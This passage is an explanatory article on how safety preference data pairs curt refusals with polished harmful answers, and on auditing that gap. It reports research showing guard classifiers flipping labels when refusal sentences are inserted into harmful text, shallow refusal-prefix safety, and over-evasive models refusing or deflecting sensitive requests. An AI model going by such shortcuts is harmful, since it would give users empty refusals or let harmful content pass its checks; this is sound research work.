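# Quality gaps between safe and unsafe responses in safety preference training

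## What a safety preference pair is and where the quality gap comes from

Safety preference training is one stage in building a chat assistant. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better response in each pair, and train a model on those marks. When the prompt asks for something harmful, the response marked better is nearly always the safer one. It is often also worse written, and the mark does not show which of these differences led to the choice.

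A safety preference pair might start with a mildly harmful request, such as a user asking for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. One response is a single line, "I can't help with that." The other opens warmly, lists what the user will need, gives the steps in order and adds a tip in case the first attempt fails. An annotator correctly marks the refusal *chosen* and the compliant answer *rejected*. But the two responses also differ in length, tone, layout and usefulness, and these non-safety differences make up the pair's quality gap.

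### From a mark to a training signal

A preference pair has three parts: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with marks, trainers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. On this model the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the scores:

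$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs, which raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

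Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible model for a reward $r$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between responses to one prompt, so that term cancels. What remains is an implicit reward,

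$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

and direct preference optimization (DPO) puts it into the same loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable. On the wifi pair, a DPO step raises the probability of the refusal relative to the tidy answer, and the step is larger when the model ranks the tidy answer above the refusal.

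Either method takes two texts and a mark showing which one the annotator chose. The loss doesn't depend on the reason for the choice, so a model can lower it by learning any property that regularly accompanies the chosen response. A property that predicts the choice without being the reason for it is a spurious feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) includes an experiment with a deliberately artificial one. In each pair, the same model wrote both responses, exactly one is safe, and the safe one is always chosen. Small blue diamonds are inserted so that their number correlates with safety. In ordinary data, curtness can be a spurious feature too. It is harder to remove than the diamonds, which a researcher can delete without changing the rest of the response.

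### Which combinations are missing

Safety and quality can vary separately, which gives four kinds of response to a harmful request.

| | Well written and useful | Badly written or curt |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A refusal that explains the objection and points to something lawful. Scarce in early datasets. | "I can't help with that." Common, and often the chosen response. |
| **Unsafe** | A clear, organized answer that complies. Common, and often the rejected response. | A muddled answer that complies, or a stock apology followed by harmful content. The apology version is nearly absent. |

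The best count of that apology version comes from *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026), which audited two datasets for training safety guards, classifiers that label responses harmful or unharmful. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of them are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labeled "harmful". These labels are on single responses, so the numbers apply to preference pairs only by analogy. But the cause Feng and colleagues point to is general. Builders of such data often get the safe responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and the harmful responses from models without safety training.

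Muddled harmful answers are harder to count, but cleaning the data probably reduces their number. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, describe a dataset of 166,800 preference comparisons on mostly harmful prompts, with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They filtered out garbled text and report 32% less of it than in BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the same group. This filtering is sensible, but it also removes some of the badly written harmful responses that would break the link between fluency and harm.

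For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta also left out whole pairs, excluding every safety comparison in which annotators chose an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer response anyway. Of the remaining pairs, 18% had a preferred safe response and an unsafe alternative, 47% had two safe responses, and 35% had two unsafe ones. So in every pair where safety differed, the safe response was the preferred one, and any other trait the safe responses shared was preferred with it.

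The quality gap is not inevitable. In one PKU-SafeRLHF pair, a representative of a company facing a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The unsafe response suggests using an intermediary. The safe response warns that bribery is illegal, mentions that there may be lawful ways to settle, and recommends an attorney. Annotators preferred the safe response for both harmlessness and helpfulness.

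### How the gap arises

Formulaic refusals are the most visible source of the quality gap. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Harmlessness responses are also shorter in Anthropic's early public data, averaging 46.4 tokens (word pieces) against 88.4 in the helpfulness set, according to Meta's figures. These averages suggest that the harmlessness data held few long, careful replies, but they don't measure the gap within a pair, because they pool chosen and rejected responses and the two sets use different prompts.

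Labeling rules don't create the quality gap, but they allow it into the preference data. The labeling prompt in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) is typical. It tells the judging model to choose the more harmless response and to consider helpfulness only if the two are equally harmless. When only one response is safe, the model should therefore choose it regardless of quality, whether it is a one-line refusal or a thoughtful one.

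Some guidelines now rate bare refusals below responses that give reasons. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, gives a bare "I can't answer this question" a harmlessness rating of 0 and reserves ratings of 2 and 3 for well-reasoned responses. Ji and colleagues make the distinction under helpfulness instead. Their guideline compares two refusals to a question about hurting people with sulfuric acid, and ranks the one that explains itself and adds first-aid advice above "Sorry, I can't help you."

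A third source of the gap is drawing the two responses from different models. Meta sampled each pair from two model variants at varying temperatures (a setting for randomness) to get more diversity. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several datasets with mixed origins, including UltraFeedback, which draws on 17 models. It also describes the common shortcut of labeling a strong model's response as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected without comparing them. This reverses the gap, so the chosen response is more polished, but the polish doesn't make it safer. When Wang and colleagues paired GPT-4o's responses with the trained model's own on safety prompts, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, yet it was still easy to get harmful answers from the resulting models.

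Anthropic has documented how its own models became evasive. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful replies and to pick the *more harmful* of two responses at each turn. The response they passed over became the preferred one in training. This method was good for finding weaknesses, but the conversations moved steadily toward worse behavior, so the data contained few examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. A model could probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognizing harmful requests and replying with something like "I can't answer that." At one stage, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all.

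Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They partly fixed it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They wanted a model, nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", that would explain why a request is harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. To train one, they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead of the worst.

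Anthropic's second paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), stated that the company's crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness, and it changed training in two ways. First, a model criticized and rewrote its own harmful replies according to written principles, and the rewrites became training examples. In the paper's wifi example, the rewrite is short but explains that hacking the neighbor's wifi would invade their privacy, advises against it and mentions possible legal trouble. Second, a model replaced the crowdworkers as the judge of harmlessness, comparing pairs of responses from a model trained partly on the rewrites.

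The evaluation also changed, and crowdworkers comparing the finished models were now told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The older human-feedback models had learned from data that predated this instruction, so part of the new model's lead comes from the changed instructions. Even so, the researchers found that the new model was virtually never evasive. Overtrained versions did pick up new stock phrases, though, adding lines like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts.

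Assistants still gave curt refusals well after 2022. OpenAI's o3 answered a request it classified as malicious with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the change for GPT-5, whose training rewards refusals that give reasons and offer constructive alternatives. Pairs from newer assistants may therefore have a smaller quality gap. But researchers still use datasets generated by older models. The experiments in *More is Less* and *Selective Tie Learning* both use PKU-SafeRLHF, whose responses come from small Alpaca models.

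### Four things a model might learn

Suppose a model has trained on many pairs like the wifi one. We can tell what it has learned only from how it treats new responses, so we need to state each possible lesson as a prediction about them.

If a model learns to associate safety with low quality, it scores the worse of two equally safe responses higher. A language model that learns this association writes curt refusals where it could have explained, and it may refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

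Better writing raises a response's score even when its harmful content stays the same. A harmful response that is written well enough scores higher than a plainly written safe one.

A response gets credit for opening with a stock refusal, whatever follows, so a careful refusal that begins another way gets none.

*The intended rule.* Safe responses score above harmful ones however either is written, and among safe responses the more useful one wins.

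| New comparison | Safety means low quality | Fluency excuses harm | Opening phrase only | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line refusal or fluent harmful answer | Refusal | Harmful answer | Refusal | Refusal |
| One-line refusal or reasoned refusal, same opening | One-line | Reasoned | No difference | Reasoned |
| Reasoned refusal without a stock opening, or clumsy harmful answer | Harmful answer, if the lesson is strong | Refusal | No difference | Refusal |

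Three of the four lessons give the correct ranking on the wifi pair, so high accuracy on such pairs is weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule.

Only "fluency excuses harm" predicts the wrong choice in the wifi pair. Training on that pair pushes against this lesson, so a model would have to learn it from other data. One possible source is pairs of two harmful responses, which made up 35% of Meta's safety data. If annotators judge the two equally harmful and break the tie by helpfulness, they choose the more useful harmful answer. Another possible source is helpfulness data, which developers usually mix in. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. Their reward models also strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections to an honest "I don't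 know". That example makes the lesson plausible but doesn't establish it, because it concerns accuracy rather than harm, and people wrote both responses by hand, whereas models generated the training data.

The opening-phrase lesson has more direct support. Qi and colleagues took base models, which have had no safety training, and forced their responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. So a model can look safe by learning a few opening words and continuing naturally from them. They also compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that the two differed much more over the first few tokens than later. The safety-trained models often continued a harmful answer that was already under way.

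Feng and colleagues found a related weakness in guard models by putting refusal sentences in front of otherwise unchanged harmful responses. WildGuard, whose training data had no harmful refusals, switched its label from "harmful" to "unharmful" on 37.72% of the harmful test responses for at least one of three refusal sentences, compared with 0.71% for three control sentences. Refusal sentences in the middle or at the end of a response also changed the label, so the shortcut for guard models is a refusal phrase anywhere in the response, not just at the start.

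Ji and colleagues point out in their guidelines that a bomb-making answer becomes less safe as it becomes more accurate and informative. A model that follows the intended rule may well score a clear harmful answer below a muddled one, just as a model that had learned "safety means low quality" would. Comparing two safe responses is a clearer test of whether a model has learned that lesson, because better writing doesn't make a safe response harmful.

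## Measuring the quality gap in a preference dataset

The quality gap varies a good deal between datasets, so it is worth measuring before training. The audit described here has five steps. The first three need a few hundred labeled pairs and a spreadsheet, and the last two need a short script.

### Step 1: Label each response

Annotators can measure the gap by rating a random sample of pairs with the chosen and rejected labels hidden. For each response, they record whether it is safe, how useful it is (say, from 1 to 5), whether it refuses, how long it is, and how it is formatted. Safety and usefulness need separate questions and ideally separate annotators, because an annotator who has just marked a response as dangerous may mark it down for usefulness too.

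The safety label should apply to the response, since a harmful prompt can get a safe reply. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 prompt-response pairs from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and found that only 3.66% were harmful. Prompt labels agreed weakly with labels on the whole exchange, mostly because the models had replied safely to prompts labeled malicious.

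Automatic safety graders can be very inaccurate. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) tested the cost model (a model that scores harmfulness) from an earlier method, Safe RLHF, on 1,000 labeled examples. It caught all 534 unsafe examples but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. An audit using that grader would find almost no pairs containing a safe response. The paper proposed a rival cost model, which made 22 such errors, so the comparison isn't impartial. But the test is easy to repeat on any grader, as long as it measures the error rates for safe and unsafe responses separately. Some disagreement over labels comes from the rubric and would remain even with a perfect grader. When *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a stricter rubric to PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels that changed were mostly on borderline responses, whose neutrally worded facts could still help someone do harm.

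A yes-or-no refusal label doesn't identify responses that are both safe and useful. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a separate label, "safe help", for responses that limit the inappropriate part of a request and offer an alternative. A human rater and an automated judge disagreed on 33 responses. The human had labeled 22 of these safe help, but the judge labeled 15 of the 22 compliance and six refusal. An audit most needs to count safe and useful responses correctly, so a person should check them.

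Usefulness is the hardest label to assign, because a person or model asked only "which is more helpful?" will mark a refusal down for being a refusal. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user asking how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks. The paper rates the other as more helpful because it follows the instruction more completely and has a better structure. Only the structure has to do with writing, since following the instruction is compliance, which no safe response to this prompt can match.

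It is better to score compliance, or how fully the response does what the user wanted, separately from quality, or how clear, accurate and useful it is for a response of its kind. The quality gap should be based on the quality score. One way to test a grader is to have it score the best refusals in the sample for quality. If none of them scores above 2 out of 5, the scale is measuring compliance.

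Length is easy to measure but is a poor substitute for quality. In the guidelines that Ji and colleagues wrote for PKU-SafeRLHF, the shorter of two sets of instructions for stealing corporate secrets ranks higher because both contain the same information. A good refusal is also rightly shorter than a full answer, since it has no procedure to explain. Sixty words may be enough to give a reason and a lawful alternative. Length should have its own column, and it is more useful to compare the length of refusals with that of other refusals.

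### Step 2: Cross-tabulate safety and usefulness

The next step is to count how often the safer response is also the more useful one. The numbers in this table are invented. Annotators have marked one response in each pair as safer, even when both are safe or both are unsafe.

| Invented sample of 100 pairs | Safer response more useful | Equally useful | Safer response less useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
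| One safe, one unsafe | 12 | 8 | 40 | 60 |
| Both safe | 13 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Both unsafe | 3 | 3 | 14 | 20 |
| All pairs | 28 | 15 | 57 | 100 |

The first row matters most for the quality gap. The third row tends to show conflict in any dataset, for the same reason as in the bomb-making example.

### Step 3: Report the mean gap and the share of conflicts

Let $q(y)$ be the usefulness score of a response. For a pair $i$ with one safe and one unsafe response, the gap is

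$$g_i = q(y_i^{\text{safe}}) - q(y_i^{\text{unsafe}})$$

The mean gap is the average of $g_i$, and the conflict share is the fraction of pairs with $g_i < 0$. Suppose the safe response in the invented sample leads by 1 point in 12 pairs, ties in 8, and trails by 2 points in 40. Then the mean gap is $(12 \times 1 + 8 \times 0 - 40 \times 2)/60 \approx -1.13$ points, and the conflict share is 40/60, or about 67%.

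An audit should report both the mean gap and the conflict share. If 17 safe responses trailed by 4 points each and the other 43 tied, the mean gap would be the same, but the conflict share would be only 28%. Someone could fix that dataset by rewriting those 17 refusals.

Researchers should also state the denominator when they report the conflict share, because the share is 57% over all 100 pairs, 67% over the 60 that compare a safe response with an unsafe one, and 77% over those 60 with ties dropped. Sixty pairs are too few for a precise estimate, as the 95% interval around 67% runs from about 55% to 79%.

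Some datasets have scores from reward models instead of human labels. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to scores, calling a pair conflicting if the score differences for two objectives have opposite signs. The paper compared training with and without such pairs, and its results suggest that some of them are useful to train on, so a high share of conflicting pairs is not by itself a reason to delete them.

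### How often the labels conflict in real datasets

PKU-SafeRLHF suits this kind of audit because its annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They first labeled each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it was harmless in all 19 harm categories, and gave unsafe responses a severity level. Then they marked which response in each pair was more helpful and which was more harmless. The two preferences agree in the bribery pair described earlier but conflict in a pair about stealing classified information from a government database. Both responses in that pair suggest phishing emails and are labeled "severe harm", but annotators found one more helpful and the other less harmful.

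Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that the two preferences conflict in 53.83% of pairs. They call the dataset BeaverTails, but the files they link to are PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, an early release. In HelpSteer, a general helpfulness dataset, they found conflicts in 11.86% of pairs when they compared three qualities and 17.94% when they compared five. Comparing more qualities can only raise the share, because one disagreement is enough to make a conflict, so 53.83% with only two is very high.

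Labeling mistakes probably don't explain it. If a fraction $e$ of each kind of label is wrong, at random and independently, then

$$c_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)^2\,\big(c_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Errors of this kind pull the conflict share $c$ toward one half. If 10% of each label's values are wrong, a dataset with no real conflicts would appear to have 18% conflicts, but an observed share of 53.83% would correspond to a true share of about 56%.

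A bigger difficulty is that the 53.83% figure covers every pair, including pairs of two harmful responses, which seem to be very common in PKU-SafeRLHF. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early public dataset. The paper gives the shares of pairs with an unsafe chosen response, with a safe rejected response, and with both a safe chosen and an unsafe rejected response. The other rows here follow by subtraction.

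| GPT-4o-mini's labels | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

So "safer" in PKU-SafeRLHF often means the less harmful of two harmful responses. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar share of safe-against-unsafe pairs in a larger release, 51,166 of more than 300,000. If the 10K release has a similar mix, much of its 53.83% comes from pairs like those in the third row of the invented table, and the conflict share for safe-against-unsafe pairs could be quite different.

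*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) counted conflicts more narrowly. From a release with about 90,000 prompts, it kept only the pairs in which the responses differed in severity and the more helpful one was not the safer one. That left 3,552 pairs, or roughly 4%. This count leaves out every conflict between two responses of equal severity, like the phishing pair, so it can't replace the 53.83%, which also comes from a different release.

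Papers also define "chosen" differently, so each paper's definition needs to be checked. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, it is the safer response. *BSO* (2026), which uses the 30K release, puts the more helpful response first and keeps the safety labels separate. Confusing the two definitions would reverse the sign of the gap in every pair where the safer response is the less helpful one.

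A comparable conflict share can't be calculated for HH-RLHF, because its annotators judged each pair on only one objective. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes how other researchers later added the missing labels synthetically. *BeaverTails* (Ji et al., 2023) reports a total of 361,903 comparisons covering both objectives, so the same calculation would work for that dataset.

There is good evidence about the quality of the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, though. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) hand-labeled about 4,200 conversations that crowdworkers had preferred as more harmless. Only 11.8% contained a proper refusal or a helpful explanation of the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had produced nonsense, repeated the question or asked for more information. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. These failed responses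 made up about four in five of the harmless conversations, which could teach a model that safety means low quality. The audit didn't grade the rejected responses in the same way, so it doesn't measure the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses.

GPT-4o-mini marked only 6.6% of chosen HH-RLHF responses as unsafe, far below that 43.7%, but the two figures come from different samples and standards. Chehbouni and colleagues accepted the crowdworkers' judgment of what was harmful, and some of the crowdworkers' provocations were as mild as a question about alphabet soup. Two automatic graders also gave very different results. *SAFER* (2025) used Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, and found 1,300 pairs with a safe chosen response and a harmful rejected one among 161,000. GPT-4o-mini found 3,969 such pairs in a pool less than a third as large.

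A high conflict share isn't enough to predict the effect of training, either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) trained a language model on a helpfulness reward alone, and the trained model still beat its starting model on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons. The paper concludes that helpfulness and harmlessness are positively correlated in language models. Perhaps the helpfulness raters had credited well-reasoned refusals, as they did in the bribery pair.

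### Step 4: Try to predict the chosen response

In the invented sample, a rule of always picking the less useful response would correctly identify the safe one in 40 of the 60 mixed pairs. Guessing on the 8 ties would add 4 more on average, for 73% accuracy without any information about safety. Researchers can use a simple classifier to search for such rules across the whole dataset.

Begin with style alone. For each response, compute a list of features $f(y)$, such as the logarithm of its length and the numbers of bullet points, headings and bold phrases. Put the two responses of each pair in random order and fit

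$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (f(y_1) - f(y_2))\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of style features as the reward, so the result is a tiny reward model that can't use the meaning of the text. Its accuracy should be measured on prompts that don't appear in its training data, where chance is 50%. If it reaches 75%, style alone could reduce a training loss substantially, and the weights $w$ show which features are responsible.

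The direction of each difference matters more than its size. Ji and colleagues selected dissimilar responses for their PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, so two responses may look very different without either style being more common among the chosen responses.

The next step is to train a second classifier on the words of the responses. It should do better than the first, but a high score is harder to interpret because words like "illegal" carry real information about safety. One check is to delete the first sentence of every response and train again. If accuracy falls steeply, the classifier relied mostly on opening phrases. Another check is to test the classifier only on pairs in which the safe response is the more useful one. If it does much worse on those pairs, it has probably learned the quality gap along with safety.

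Easy separation can have practical costs, as the GPT-4o pairs in *More is Less* showed.

### Step 5: Check how uniform the safe responses are

A thousand safe responses may contain only a handful of different refusals. The quickest check is to find the ten most common five-word openings among the safe responses and report the share of responses that begin with one of them, then do the same for the unsafe responses. This is better than searching for a fixed list of apologies, because the wording of refusals changes over time. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) found apologies in more than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in only 0–4% by early 2026.

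Self-BLEU measures repetition through the whole response. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation for how much a text overlaps with reference texts. BLEU takes the share $p_n$ of the text's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the references, for $n$ from 1 to 4, and combines them:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $B$ penalizes texts shorter than their references and equals 1 otherwise. When "I can't help with that" is scored against "I can't help with this", four of the five words match, as do three of the four two-word sequences, two of the three three-word sequences and one of the two four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.2, and its fourth root is about 0.67. Self-BLEU scores each response this way against all the others in the set and averages the results, so a set of identical responses scores 1.

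Self-BLEU rises with the number of responses because each response has more references to match. It also rises when the prompts share a topic. A fair comparison therefore uses equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts.

Perplexity measures how predictable a response is to a particular language model. For a response of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

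A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Stock refusals usually have low perplexity under a chat model that has learned to produce them. The natural model for measuring perplexity is the one about to be trained, because DPO uses that model's probabilities as its reference.

Neither perplexity nor self-BLEU measures quality. Clear prose can have low perplexity, but so can a sentence repeated over and over, and garbled text usually has high perplexity and low self-BLEU. If only the safe responses combine low perplexity with high self-BLEU, that suggests most of the refusals came from a template. Reading twenty of them is enough to check this.

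### What makes one refusal better than another

After separating out the refusals, an auditor can grade them using the taxonomy in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, which draws on linguistic research into how people say no. The taxonomy has three layers. The first records whether the model did what the user asked in full, in part or not at all. The second records the reason given for a refusal, if any: a lack of ability, the model's own rules, or the harm or illegality of the act. The third records how the model expressed the refusal, including apologies, sympathy, criticism of the request and alternatives.

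As a reply to the request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, "I can't help with that" is an explicit refusal with no reason or additions. A better reply might decline because using the network without permission is illegal, then suggest asking for the guest password and mention that public libraries usually have free wifi. Under the taxonomy, this reply would have an ethical reason, criticism of the act and an "executed alternative", meaning that it gives substantive help rather than just offering it.

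Li, Wang and colleagues applied these labels to 3,200 responses, 200 from each of 16 models. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% gave none. More than half (55%) offered an alternative or a change of topic, but only 39% provided one. The refusals without a reason came largely from older models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and Llama-3.1-8B gave none in 77%. A dataset that takes its safe responses from models of that generation will probably contain many refusals without a reason.

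The taxonomy describes refusals without ranking them, but *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) summarizes user studies as showing that people generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives. Adding more features doesn't always improve a refusal, though. About 40% of refusals to prompts about suicide and self-harm criticized the request, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. Expressing sympathy can also make a refusal worse. When asked how to paralyze someone with a knife, one model suggested that the user might want to see a mental health professional, which could easily sound like an accusation.

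For an audit, three extra columns would capture most of the quality gap: whether the refusal gives a reason, whether it provides a real alternative, and whether its tone suits the request. A model can fill in the first fairly reliably. GPT-5.5 matched the human labels for the type of reason on 93.5% of 77 refusals, but only 83% for executed alternatives. The label for alternatives also records only whether one is present, so a person still has to judge whether it would have helped the user.

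## What a training loss learns from pairs with a quality gap

When a reward has only two inputs, we can work out exactly what training learns from a quality gap. The answer depends heavily on which other pairs are in the training data.

### A reward with two features

Let $s$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one, and let $q$ be the response's quality on some numerical scale. The reward is

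$$r = a\,s + b\,q$$

and training sets the weights $a$ and $b$. A negative $b$ favors clumsy writing, which is the lesson "safety means low quality". With a positive $b$, a harmful answer outscores a safe one once its lead in quality exceeds $a/b$, so a small $a/b$ is the lesson "fluency excuses harm". The intended rule needs a positive $b$ and a ratio $a/b$ larger than any quality lead a harmful answer could have.

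Only the differences within a pair matter. If $\Delta s$ and $\Delta q$ are the chosen response's values minus the rejected one's, the training loss is

$$\sum_{\text{kinds of pair}} \log\!\big(1+e^{-(a\Delta s + b\Delta q)}\big) + 0.05\,(a^2+b^2)$$

The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, with each kind of pair counted equally, plus a penalty that keeps the weights small, much as DPO keeps a model near its starting point.

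### Four training sets

Start with pairs like the wifi example, in which the chosen response is safe but one unit clumsier ($\Delta s = 1$, $\Delta q = -1$). The score difference is $a - b$, so raising $a$ and lowering $b$ reduce the loss equally. At the minimum,

$$0.1\,a = \sigma(-(a-b)), \qquad 0.1\,b = -\sigma(-(a-b))$$

Hence $b = -a$, and solving $0.1a = \sigma(-2a)$ numerically gives $a = 1.06$ and $b = -1.06$. The reward rises as much for a unit of clumsiness as for safety. A reward based on safety alone could fit these pairs equally well with $a = 2.13$ and $b = 0$, but its penalty would be twice as large.

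Suppose the training data also includes ordinary pairs, where the prompt is harmless, both responses are equally safe, and the chosen response is one unit better ($\Delta s = 0$, $\Delta q = 1$). These pairs push $b$ up, against the downward push from the safety pairs, and the minimum moves to $a = 2.15$ and $b = 0.85$. The reward now rises with writing quality again, and a harmful answer needs a quality lead of about 2.5 units to outscore a safe one.

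If a developer replaces the safety pairs with pairs matched on quality ($\Delta s = 1$, $\Delta q = 0$) and keeps the ordinary pairs, the safety and quality weights are both 1.63. A harmful answer then needs a quality lead of only 1 unit to score as high as a safe one.

The safe response can also be the better written one, as in the datasets that pair a strong model's safe responses with a weaker model's harmful ones. If it is better by one unit, training attributes the preference for it partly to safety and partly to quality, and the ordinary pairs raise the weight on quality further. The weights become $a = 0.68$ and $b = 1.94$.

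| Training pairs | $a$ | $b$ | When a harmful answer outscores a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response one unit clumsier | 1.06 | −1.06 | When it is more than 1 unit clumsier |
| Safe response one unit clumsier, plus ordinary pairs | 2.15 | 0.85 | When it is more than 2.5 units better |
| Quality-matched safety pairs, plus ordinary pairs | 1.63 | 1.63 | When it is more than 1 unit better |
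| Safe response one unit better, plus ordinary pairs | 0.68 | 1.94 | When it is more than 0.35 units better |

Which false lesson appears therefore depends on the mix of data. Training on clumsy refusals alone produces a reward for clumsiness, but adding enough ordinary pairs turns it into a reward for quality. With this penalty, $b$ changes sign at about one ordinary pair for every three safety pairs.

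Lopsided pairs, in which a clumsy safe response beats a polished harmful one, also provide evidence that safety outranks fluency. Matched pairs contain no information about how large a quality disadvantage safety should outweigh, because the safe response never has one to overcome. The break-even point of 1 unit reflects only the equal weights on the two kinds of pair. Deleting every lopsided pair may remove the preference for curt refusals but also make polished harmful answers more competitive.

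### Mean bias and leakage

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same mechanism for any number of features. Its results cover both DPO and reward models, assuming that scores are weighted sums of fixed features and that training changes the weights only a little.

For small score differences $m$, the curve $\sigma(-m)$ is close to the straight line $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$. Ignoring the penalty, the minimum then satisfies two linear equations. With $E$ for the average over training pairs, their solution for the quality weight is

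$$b = \frac{2\,\big(E[\Delta s^2]\,E[\Delta q] - E[\Delta s\,\Delta q]\,E[\Delta s]\big)}{E[\Delta s^2]\,E[\Delta q^2] - E[\Delta s\,\Delta q]^2}$$

The numerator has two terms, and each is a separate way for a feature to gain weight.

The term with $E[\Delta q]$ is what Moya and colleagues call mean bias. If chosen responses are clumsier on average, $b$ starts to fall at the very first training step. This is what happens with the lopsided safety pairs alone. (The denominator is zero for that dataset, because safety and clumsiness always occur together, so the penalty has to determine how they share the credit.)

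The other term, leakage, can give a feature weight even when the feature favors neither side on average. In the second training set in the table, for example, the chosen response is one unit worse in half the pairs and one unit better in the other half, so $E[\Delta q] = 0$ and $b$ doesn't move at first. As $a$ grows, the reward ranks the safety pairs correctly by a wider margin, and their downward push on $b$ weakens. The ordinary pairs don't differ in safety, so they keep pushing $b$ up. Checking only whether chosen responses are longer or shorter on average would miss an effect like this.

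Moya and colleagues proved that the spurious feature gets a nonzero weight if either the mean difference or the correlation is nonzero, unless the two terms cancel exactly. In simulations with linear models, the formula predicted the learned weights well for small score differences and underestimated them for larger ones.

Only part of the quality gap is spurious. Bullet points and stock openings may be spurious, but reasons and lawful alternatives make a refusal more useful. Training should keep a positive weight on usefulness and put zero weight on style that doesn't add to it.

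### Why more data doesn't help

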